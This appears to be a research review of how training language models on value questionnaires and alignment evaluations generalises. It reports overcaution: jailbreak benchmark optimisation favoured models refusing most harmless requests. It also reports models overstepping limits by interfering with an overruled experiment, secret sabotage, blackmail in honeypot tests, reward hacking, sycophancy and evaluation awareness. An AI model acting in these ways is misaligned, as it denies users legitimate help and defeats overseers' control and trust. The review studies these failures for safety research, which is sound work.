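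Other measures didn't follow the theory so neatly:

- Stated confidence, trust in others and giving up on hard problems changed with any negative belief, so they don't point to a particular one.
- Models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable deals more often, the opposite of the prediction.
- Agreement with a user's wrong answer did not change reliably.
- Abandoning an answer after a user objected became much more common with negative beliefs in Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed in Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 E4B.

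Training on gloomy sentences may make a model assign higher probability to gloomy replies in any situation, which could explain part of the questionnaire result. To check this in Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues measured how probable each reply was after the bare instruction "Say something" and subtracted this from its score. The shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief, so much of the original shift was a general tendency to produce such sentences. That tendency could reflect a broad disposition or a habit of style, so the behavioural effects are stronger evidence.

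Rating scales were a poor way to detect the change. On established scales for self-esteem, loneliness and similar traits, the trained models' ratings shifted in the expected positive or negative direction, but mostly didn't show which belief the researchers had trained. A developer who relied on such scales could miss a specific change that shows up in behaviour.

### Side effects on other values

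Changing one value can change others, and Schwartz's theory predicts some of this. When Nie and colleagues lowered a value, ratings of the other nine moved up or down by an average of 0.18 points in Qwen3, 0.31 in Falcon3 and 0.56 in Llama 3.1, even though the models were explicitly trained to keep those ratings the same. The worst case was security in Llama 3.1, where the other values moved by 0.89 points while security fell by 3.07.

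Averages can hide side effects. Suppose training a model to value power less makes it more benevolent in half of all situations and less benevolent in the other half. Its average benevolence stays the same, although its behaviour has changed almost everywhere. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose a measure that can detect such changes. They have models rate about 9,000 actions in everyday scenes before and after an intervention, calculate how much each value changed in each scene, and correlate these changes for every pair of values. The "tax" summarises the strength of all the correlations, positive or negative, so it is high when values tend to change together. Any joint change counts towards the tax, even one that a developer would welcome.

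Most of Chen and Shen's evidence comes from prompts with examples that favour or oppose a value. The tax was between 0.09 and 0.15 in every such condition for four models. They conclude that interventions with similar effects on the target value can have very different side effects, but this range is narrow, and some correlation would appear by chance even if the values changed independently. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most strongly linked to the others.

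The fine-tuning experiments covered only one model, Qwen3-4B, and the training didn't reliably change the target value. On a scale from −1 to 1, supervised fine-tuning to reduce stimulation had an average effect of 0.25 in the intended direction, but training to reduce power had almost none (−0.01). Training to raise security lowered it with both supervised fine-tuning (−0.12) and DPO (−0.15). The side effects, or "tax", were similar whether the target moved the right way or the wrong way, so these results are of little use for estimating the side effects of successful training. Developers therefore need to check the target value and the side effects separately.

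Training on free text has side effects too. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of answers from existing preference data in which only one answer expressed a given value, then used DPO to make models prefer that answer. They tested 15 values, including empathy, honesty and privacy, in eight models. Training on one value also increased the expression of related values and sometimes of contrasting ones. Positive values made the models safer, but every value made them more validating and sycophantic and their language more human-like.

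A benevolence score could easily reward that last change, since flattery and reassurance look considerate. Arora and colleagues also used the same language model to identify values in the training data and in the trained models' answers. Their figures for the values themselves may therefore share that model's biases, the problem with graders described earlier.

### Loss of variety

Questionnaire training can also make answers more uniform. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, studied models that predict how people answer the World Values Survey. The model reads a description of a respondent's background and outlook, about 60 words long, and predicts that person's answer. Ziaei fine-tuned models on 15 questions and tested them on six others, with respondents from 12 countries. These models don't report values of their own, but the training uses the same kind of material, with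 one correct rating per prompt.

The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 70B, improved from 49.7% to 57.9% correct on the unseen questions. But the spread (standard deviation) of its answers within each country fell from 64% to 50% of the spread among real respondents. The five Western countries kept 70–87% of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Real answers averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria.

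Survey training increased this uniformity but was not its main cause. The base model's answers varied more than people's (122%), and ordinary instruction tuning had already reduced this to 59%. GPT-4o, which Ziaei did not fine-tune, also answered "never" for everyone on the question about violence. Survey training did improve accuracy, but accuracy is easy to score well on here, since always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%.

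One of Ziaei's attempted remedies was reinforcement learning with Qwen 3.5 9B, where each answer earned a reward equal to the share of real respondents in the same country who gave that answer. Suppose 60% of people answer 1 and 40% answer 2. A model that reproduces this split earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a model that always answers 1 earns 0.60. The reward was meant to preserve the distribution, but it favours giving the most common answer every time. In the experiment, the spread fell from 73% to 21% of the human level.

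Models can instead be trained to predict the whole distribution of answers, meaning the share of a group that gives each one. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,362 survey questions in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. The training reduced the distance between predicted and real distributions by up to 46%, and the improvement carried over to new surveys and groups. Adding other kinds of training data may also help. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on World Values Survey data alone made models' representations of different cultures more alike and interfered with factual knowledge. Adding short stories about social situations made those representations more distinct again.

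For a benevolence score, the equivalent risk is that a model gives every helpful action a 6. Its average would be excellent, but its ratings would no longer distinguish a small favour from a major sacrifice.

### Did the models learn only the format?

Two results suggest that Nie and colleagues' models learned more than a habit of writing lower numbers. The models' verdicts on disputes contain no numbers, yet five values moved in the expected direction in those verdicts in all three models. In the wording experiment, active descriptions affected the verdicts more than passive ones did, and a habit of answering 1 should not produce that difference.

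Some of the learning was nevertheless specific to the format. Conformity is the clearest case, since its ratings dropped sharply but the change did not transfer under the original wording. Song and colleagues found a related pattern in ordinary instruction tuning. In four pairs of models, tuning raised the share of variation in questionnaire answers explained by the value or trait behind each item from 42% to 61%. The rise was smaller in all four pairs for items reworded to hide their purpose, although four pairs are too few to be conclusive. Training seems to change answers most when it is easy to tell what the question is about.

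The dispute results may also overstate transfer. Nie and colleagues scored each trained version only on disputes about the value it was trained on, so they can't rule out a general change in how harshly it judges people. If most posts about security have the same expected verdict, a model that simply became harsher would appear to value security less. The hedonism results give some reason to suspect this. Training failed to lower Falcon3's hedonism ratings, yet its verdicts on hedonism disputes moved by 8.1% in the expected direction. There were only 20 such posts, so this could be chance. Scoring each version on disputes about the other values, such as the security version on benevolence disputes, would provide the missing discriminant evidence.

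A mixture of real transfer and format-specific learning explains these results better than either alone. Transfer was strongest when training lowered a value that the model had rated highly, when the descriptions were about actions, and when the new task clearly involved the same value. Wu and colleagues add that a model learns more from reactions presented as its own. A developer who wants to make a model more benevolent can arrange most of these conditions, but not the first, because the aim is to raise a value rather than lower it.

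The tests also covered only some response formats. The disputes had three fixed verdicts, the games had numbered actions, and the 17 behavioural measures compared the probabilities of prepared responses. None of these experiments examined the advice a model wrote in its own words after being trained on ratings. That is the harder test, because questionnaire profiles and free answers were almost unrelated even in models not trained on a questionnaire.

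## What happened when models were trained on alignment evaluations?

Alignment evaluations measure what a model does, so training on them avoids relying on self-descriptions, which are only weakly linked to behaviour. Developers use these evaluations to look for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and similar failures. In one well-known test, the model manages a company's email. The emails show that an employee is about to shut the model down and is having an affair, and the test measures whether the model blackmails the employee. A developer can train on the share of runs without blackmail, as with any other value score.

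### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in this test, and it tried to train the behaviour away. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, many of them on Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's main score is the average rate of misaligned choices in three "honeypot" tests, which give the model a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

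The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots that closely resembled the test, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Despite the similarity to the test, the rate of misaligned choices fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's usual preference model worked even worse, probably because it graded such situations incorrectly.

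The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. They added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before a conversation starts, while generating the transcripts. The best version told the model to be transparent, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training. The model still made the right choice in every transcript, and it now explained the choice in ethical terms more often. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

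Training on test-like scenarios improved the models' results on the honeypots but did not reduce misalignment in automated audits that the researchers had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

### Training on advice to users

Training on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma, not the model, worked better. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The model discusses safeguards but declines to name a threshold, because the people responsible for the grid should decide that. Three million tokens of such advice lowered the honeypot rate by the same amount as 85 million tokens of test-like material. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated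 assessment of misaligned behaviour.

The advice format alone barely lowered the honeypot rate. Claude drafted each answer, compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (a document that describes how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote it to fit better. When the researchers left out the rewrite, the honeypot rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. When they left out the step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure. Improving the answers therefore mattered far more than improving the questions. However, a rewrite can change the reasons an answer gives, its thoroughness and its agreement with the constitution all at once, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

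Varying the format of the training chats also helped. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning on chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safeguards. They then made a second version with the same user messages, more varied and complex system prompts, and definitions of tools (software functions the model can call) that were of no use for any of the requests. Mixing in this version made the honeypot score improve faster. The researchers call the effect substantial in their summary, but small but significant in the detailed results.

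This fits the toy model, where more varied formats shift learning from habits towards the disposition. But the honeypots also involve tools and elaborate system prompts, so the change may have helped only by making the training more like the test. The tools and new system prompts were added together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

### Do the gains hold in released models?

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on honeypots like these. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the original test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with constitution documents, advice and more varied reinforcement learning.

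An outside test supports the same conclusion. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each model 25 times on each of 35 office scenarios from seven industries. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was close to zero under every kind of threat. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

A model that rarely misbehaves in one set of scenarios may still misbehave often in another. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where the project lead had overruled the model's ethical objection to an experiment. Sonnet 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models always told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly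 sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and refined this one partly against Opus 4.5, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they show that training can remove blackmail from a familiar test while a related willingness to override instructions remains.

### Optimising one benchmark or several

Kutasov and colleagues varied the training material and measured the results on much the same tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) varied how many tests the developer tries to improve. The researchers in the title were AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and a team of five worked on each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, used each to train a small open model for about half an hour, and decided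 what to try next based on the scores. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

Headroom is the gap between the untrained model's score and the best possible score. The results are given as headroom closed, the share of that gap that training removes. A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 on a scale with a maximum of 1 closes half of its headroom. A negative figure means the model got worse.

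In the main experiments, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and the combined score rewarded only methods that improved all of them. For comparison, the researchers had one team optimise a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it made the score on one worse by 11.9% of the headroom and closed 2.0% on the other. That is less transfer than the toy model predicted, since even with deliberately unfavourable numbers it had a tenth of the gain appearing in a reserved format.

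A single team could have been unlucky, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods:

| Optimised benchmark | Headroom closed by a typical agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
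| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers then tested each team's winner on three measures of refusal that the team hadn't optimised. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. Each winner improved on one of these measures and got worse on the other two.

A single benchmark also rewarded indiscriminate refusal. The researchers disqualified any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the disqualified methods closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for the rest. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, although the required minimum was 58%. Without the disqualification rule, a developer choosing by the score would often have picked a model that refuses almost everything.

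Optimising several benchmarks gave much better results. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised. This benchmark differed more from the optimised ones for some failures than for others. For prompt injection, it used tasks with tools instead of plain text, while for power-seeking it used different games from the same collection. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, they reduced failures in Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model generates conversations to provoke a failure and then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

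Along with the gains, scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop on its own could be chance, but ten drops out of ten probably are not.

For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower marks are safer:

| Position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
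|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. From the middle to the top, benchmark scores kept rising but audit results barely changed. The later gains may have been mostly specific to the benchmarks. However, four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow progress, and Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

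The agents' choice of training objective mattered too. For sycophancy, supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the headroom, even though the agents could construct almost any training data. This rose to 18.7% when they could also use self-distillation, which trains a model to match the answer probabilities of a reference version of itself. Without restrictions, they reached 26.4%. One recipe in the agents' notes directly trains for invariance by teaching the model to answer a question under pressure from a user as it would without the pressure. The comparison covers one failure in one small model, but it suggests that the training method can matter as much as the data.

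In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, they raised the checkpoint's alignment score in Petri to 65%, while the released model scored 72%. But the agents optimised the Petri score directly, so it was no longer an independent test.

### Evidence for broad transfer

Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that training can generalise. Training a model on beneficial traits raised the score on similar conversations from 0.406 to 0.607. To see how far the gain extended, they ran 53 independently built evaluations with their own formats and grading procedures. The trained model did better than the control on 44 of them and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were significant.

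To check whether the training had merely covered the same topics as the evaluations, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model only on health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the health conversations involved programming. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations. Shared subject matter therefore can't explain the results.

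As another control, the researchers trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The gains evidently came from the reward for those traits rather than from the conversations alone.

More frequent refusals may explain part of the trained model's better results. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, where refusing is often the safe answer, compared with 13.2% for the control. Among cases where both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

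The trained model might also have become better at recognising when it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real conversations with users, which look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The other 37 must have improved by about 11.5 points on average. Evaluation awareness could explain part of this gap, but the real conversations may also have left less room for improvement.

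Some of the trained model's alignment gains may also come from better general judgment, which would not show that its values had changed. Its scores rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on a software engineering benchmark, even though its extra training targeted neither.

The training transferred more widely than correlations across existing models suggested. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between alignment evaluations was only 0.107, although this was more than chance would explain. Training on one score can therefore still improve another when the correlation between them is low.

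In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) achieved broad transfer with very little outside material. They gave the open model Qwen 3.6-27B a document describing the desired behaviour, adapted largely from Claude's constitution. The model then wrote its own training dilemmas and grading criteria, and marked its own answers. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody had authorised an action, so a model that always refused or always complied would fail one dilemma in a typical pair.

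All the training used single questions and answers in chat, but two of the four main tests required the model to act over several steps with tools. The researchers trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning:

| Test result (%) | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and other unethical acts by an email agent | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
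| Harmful tasks carried out with tools | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Harmless tasks carried out with tools | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Power-seeking responses | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Correct answers after a user objects | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

The model became much less likely to commit blackmail but only slightly more resistant to a user's objections. A developer who saw only the blackmail result would have overestimated the change.

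The transfer also depended on whether the model reasoned before acting. When Zhang and colleagues switched off this reasoning, the fine-tuned model's rate of unethical acts rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. That is still far below the untrained model's 84.0% without reasoning, but roughly half of the improvement disappeared. Developers should therefore test a trained model in every mode in which people will use it.

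The results also depended on the grading and on the dilemmas used. With reinforcement learning, rewarding only agreement with the general document raised the score for harmful tasks to 26.7, above the untrained model's 22.6. Rewarding only the criteria specific to each dilemma lowered the score to 16.1 but had little effect on the email agent. The two rewards together worked better than either alone. Training on first drafts of the dilemmas, before the model had checked and revised them, raised the email agent's rate of unethical acts from 9.0% to 20.3%.

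### Training on documents about AI

Developers can also try to influence a model's behaviour with documents, without showing it examples of its own conduct. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests this with about 230,000 synthetic documents, or 340 million tokens, on a model similar to o4-mini. Midtraining comes between the initial training on text and the later training on tasks. One copy was trained on stories, articles and lectures about AI systems that behave well, another was trained on documents about systems that behave badly, and a control skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

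On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions derived from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents slightly less. In seven chat evaluations, the two document-trained models mostly had similar scores. The model trained on documents about good behaviour did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores across the agentic evaluations did not differ significantly.

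In the chat evaluations, both document-trained models matched or beat the control. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the model, regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behaved. If so, researchers who only compare a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI with a model trained without these documents could mistake an effect of the topic for an effect of the good behavior described.

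Kutasov and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found much stronger effects. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's targeted only reasoning skills. The documents and models differed too, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

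Even after the successful document training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A score based only on questions about Claude could therefore partly measure a model's knowledge of how Claude is supposed to behave.

Models that learn to reward hack, meaning that they exploit flaws in a task's scoring, can become misaligned in other ways as well. Telling the model during training that such exploits are acceptable in this context largely prevents the wider damage. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training a model on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour would have the same effect. The model expressed this belief under direct questioning, under adversarial prompts and in debates, but the belief did not prevent it from becoming misaligned. The model's consistent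 answers across question formats did not show whether the belief would change its behaviour as intended, which had to be tested directly.

### Variety, reasons and distance

The experiments differ in how varied the training is, whether it includes reasons, and how different the test is from the training. These differences could explain their results.

| Source | Training | Written reasons | Test | Result |
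|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Test-like scenarios | Few | Similar scenarios | 22% to 15% misaligned |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Test-like scenarios | Yes | Similar scenarios | 22% to about 3% misaligned |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice to users | Yes | Model's own dilemmas | 22% to about 1% misaligned |
| Chen and colleagues | Methods chosen on one benchmark | Varied | Other benchmarks for the same failure | Almost no transfer |
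| Chen and colleagues | Methods chosen on three to five benchmarks | Varied | One unseen benchmark per failure | All ten improved |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for traits in twelve domains | Not required | 53 independent evaluations | 44 improved |
| Zhang and colleagues | Self-written dilemmas | Yes | Email agent | 79.1% to 3.8% misaligned |
| OpenAI | Stories and articles about AI | Yes | Chat and agentic tests | No consistent benefit from good examples |

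Variety has the most direct support, because Chen and colleagues changed the number of benchmarks while keeping the rest of their procedure much the same. But variety can come from many sources, and Jagadeesh and colleagues achieved wide transfer from a single domain. In *SIGMA*, writing two pairs of dilemmas from each starting scenario instead of one pair reduced the email agent's rate of unethical acts from 9.8% to 1.1%, but writing eight pairs gave 3.8%. More examples built on the same ideas soon stop helping, much as nine paraphrases of a questionnaire may count as one format.

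It is less clear whether giving reasons helps. Adding ethical reasoning to the same kind of scenario reduced misaligned choices from 15% to 3%, but the instructions behind that reasoning also encouraged transparency and deference to humans. *SIGMA* makes a more specific comparison between versions of a document on desired behaviour. Training had less effect when the document was reduced to its headings, but a version that spelled out detailed rules worked about as well as one that explained the values behind them. The benefit may therefore come from detailed guidance, whether or not it gives reasons.

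Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also seems neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour without supplying model explanations, and the gains spread widely. OpenAI's documents explained why the fictional systems chose one action over the other, but the good examples brought no consistent benefit in chat and agentic tests.

In OpenAI's results, the effect of training shrank as the tests moved away from the training material. However, distance doesn't always prevent transfer. The advice conversations were further from the honeypots than the test-like scenarios were, yet training on them worked at least as well with far less data. A gain is also more convincing when the test is further from the training material, so the 3% on honeypots after training on honeypots is weaker evidence of a changed disposition than the similar result after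 training on advice.

The three features cannot be ranked because the experiments used different models, training methods and amounts of data. The results for sycophancy show that the training method alone can have a large effect. Another weakness is that most of these tests rely on language models to grade behaviour. In *SIGMA*, the model's own judgments also determined what it learned.

Evaluation awareness could have inflated several of the results. Kutasov et al. chose models whose initial training predates the publication of the blackmail test, so the models can't have read about it, but they could still have recognised an artificial scenario as a test. Zhang et al. and OpenAI both leave the effect of evaluation awareness to future research, and Jagadeesh et al. address it only partly, with evaluations that use real conversations.

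### Can developers predict transfer before training?

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* tests whether developers can predict which behaviours a training target will change. The researchers trained four base models on one value at a time, with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They measured how training on each of 49 values changed the model's behaviour on 66 values, using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

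An effect is positive if training on one value makes the model act on another more often. The size of a positive effect is the fraction of the gap to 100% that training closes. If a model acts on honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios and training on fairness raises this to 80%, the effect is 0.5. If the share instead falls to 30%, the effect is −0.5, because the model lost half of its original score.

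The similarity between descriptions of the values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal representations of the values worked better, with a correlation of about 0.45. To obtain these representations, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, for responses that support a value and for responses that oppose it. They used the difference between the two averages to represent the value.

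Training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty, but a similarity is the same in both directions, so no method based on similarity could have reached a correlation above about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore useful for deciding which side effects to look for first, but not for ruling any out.

The same representations helped predict how robust a model's training was. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* describes 64 further versions of one model, each trained on six values at once. The researchers inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation, as though the model had written it, and checked whether the model's later replies followed the values again. They did so more often when the six values had more similar representations (correlation 0.43). The similarity of the values' descriptions again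 had no clear relation to the outcome.

Theories of human values, such as Schwartz's circle, may be an equally poor guide to which values will change together in a language model during training. Groups of values derived from one model's activations matched the observed training effects better than an existing classification based on such theories.

These predictions concern transfer from one value to another, and all were tested on value conflicts. They don't show whether a gain in benevolence on a questionnaire will carry over to free conversation, or whether a gain in chat will carry over to tool use. After their jailbreak experiments, Chen and colleagues concluded that developers can hardly foresee how well training on a given benchmark will generalise. To find out whether a gain transfers between formats, developers still have to train the model and test it in formats left out of training.

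## Which checks should a score pass before it is used in training?

No accepted standard lists the checks that a value score should pass before a developer trains on it. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced voluntary draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), it acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Value scores belong to that category. The ISO (2025) specification for testing AI systems is a general guide to applying existing testing standards.

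Researchers have no settled routine for checking scores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark was valid, and few used statistical tests. Researchers who use the paper's checklist are meant to explain every item they skip, a practice worth adopting for training scores too.

A developer therefore has to assemble a procedure from several sources. The ten checks in this table are ordered roughly from fewest to most resources required, and few of their thresholds have a published source. "Tolerance" means the largest shift that the developer considers harmless.

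| Check | Pass rule | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | Grader can score at least 98% of answers in every format | Illustrative |
| Room to improve | Untrained model scores between 0.05 and 0.9 out of 1, on at least 25 samples | Chen and colleagues |
| Repeatability | 95% interval for the average within ±0.2 on a five-point scale | Lin's example |
| Rewording | Shift within a tolerance of one fifth of the planned gain | Illustrative |
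| Order and direction | Same tolerance, and the same choice in both orders for 80% of pairs | Illustrative |
| Ratings, choices and free text | Correlation of at least 0.5 across models | Illustrative |
| Chat, tools and languages | At least half of a known difference between two models remains | Illustrative |
| Grader stability | Marks shift by less than the tolerance after each edit | Illustrative |
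| Sensitivity | A model with less of the value scores clearly lower in every format | No number needed |
| Empty strategies | No fixed strategy outscores the untrained model | Illustrative |

### Usable answers and room to improve

The developer first collects a few hundred answers in each format and counts how many the grader can score. Answers that stop too early, ignore the required layout or repeat the question need a separate count, because giving them the lowest score makes a technical fault look like evidence that the model lacks the value being measured.

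In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested three programs that automatically rewrite a prompt to raise a score. The score was accuracy on questions that require information from several paragraphs. The prompt also told the model to cite its sources, keep its answers short and reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the text didn't contain the answer, but none of these requirements affected the score. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and rules before the main runs. Under one rule, an answer with no readable result was counted as violating every requirement that applied to it.

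The rewritten prompts raised accuracy by 21 to 34 percentage points. But the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined fell from 89.3% to between 22.2% and 58.0%, depending on the program. Someone using that share as an honesty score would conclude that the new prompts made the model bluff more often.

The new prompts made the model reason before answering, but the experiment limited answers to 200 tokens, so between 14% and 47% of them ended before the result appeared. Raising only the limit, to 1,024 tokens, made the apparent failure disappear. The same prompts then produced no unreadable answers, and the model declined 87.8–90.4% of the unanswerable questions. Han and Kim ran this second test only after seeing the first results, and they used a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

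Layout can cause the same problem. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on the Portrait Values Questionnaire and 1,613 two-option dilemmas. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave no answer in the required format for 42.5% of the questionnaire items. Some of its replies left out part of the prescribed sentence or used a Chinese colon.

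The 98% threshold limits the error that missing answers can cause. On a scale from 1 to 6, two answers can differ by at most 5 points, so if 2% are missing, the average can be off by at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. A score that fails needs a longer output limit, a more tolerant parser or clearer instructions. Refusals need separate treatment because declining to answer can itself reflect a value.

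Chen and colleagues used a benchmark in their experiments with automated researchers only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A score above 0.9 leaves little room to improve, and a score near zero may mean that the model lacks the ability to do the task. On a 1-to-6 rating scale, 0.9 corresponds to 5.5, so a planned gain of 0.5 points would take a model that starts there to the top of the scale.

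Each benchmark also needed at least 25 samples that the grader could score. Templated variants of the same scenario counted as one sample, so a benchmark with ten scenarios in five wordings each would have only ten samples and would fail.

The researchers also read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from every candidate benchmark. The paper version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), lists four conditions for admission:

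- The reference labels are correct.
- The benchmark differs from the others for the same failure in its subject, data source, grader or type of interaction.
- The answers show the behaviour in question, not a misunderstanding of the task.
- The evaluation takes no more than about 30 minutes.

The third condition matters most for a value score. Reading 25 answers would probably have revealed the truncation in Han and Kim's experiment, because it affected at least one answer in seven.

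### Repeatability

To measure repeatability, the developer gives the same model the same questions many times, each in a new session. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or as many as it takes for the 95% confidence interval of the average to narrow to about ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, reaching ±0.2 takes about 24 runs, since 1.96 × 0.5/√24 = 0.2.

Repeated runs are still necessary when the temperature is set to 0. Lin points out that rounding errors and unannounced model updates can still change the answers. Repeated runs can also mislead, because some software saves a model's reply and returns it when the same prompt comes again, which makes any score look perfectly repeatable.

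Counting changed answers is a poor substitute for measuring how much the average score varies. When Du and colleagues asked every question ten times, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every questionnaire item but never on the two-option dilemmas. They suspect that the number of options explains part of this difference. A count also treats a change from 5 to 6 the same as a change from 1 to 6.

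Repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence about a model, so the analysis has to separate variation between runs from variation between questions. Mixed-effects models do this. Based on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, NIST reports that they often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

A score that fails this check can usually be repaired with more questions or more runs. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can instead average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, rather than use the printed rating. But good repeatability is little evidence that a score will hold under other wordings. Mistral-7B gave identical questionnaire ratings in all ten repeats, yet after minor changes to the prompts, only 20.5% of its answers matched the originals.

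### Rewording and the equivalence test

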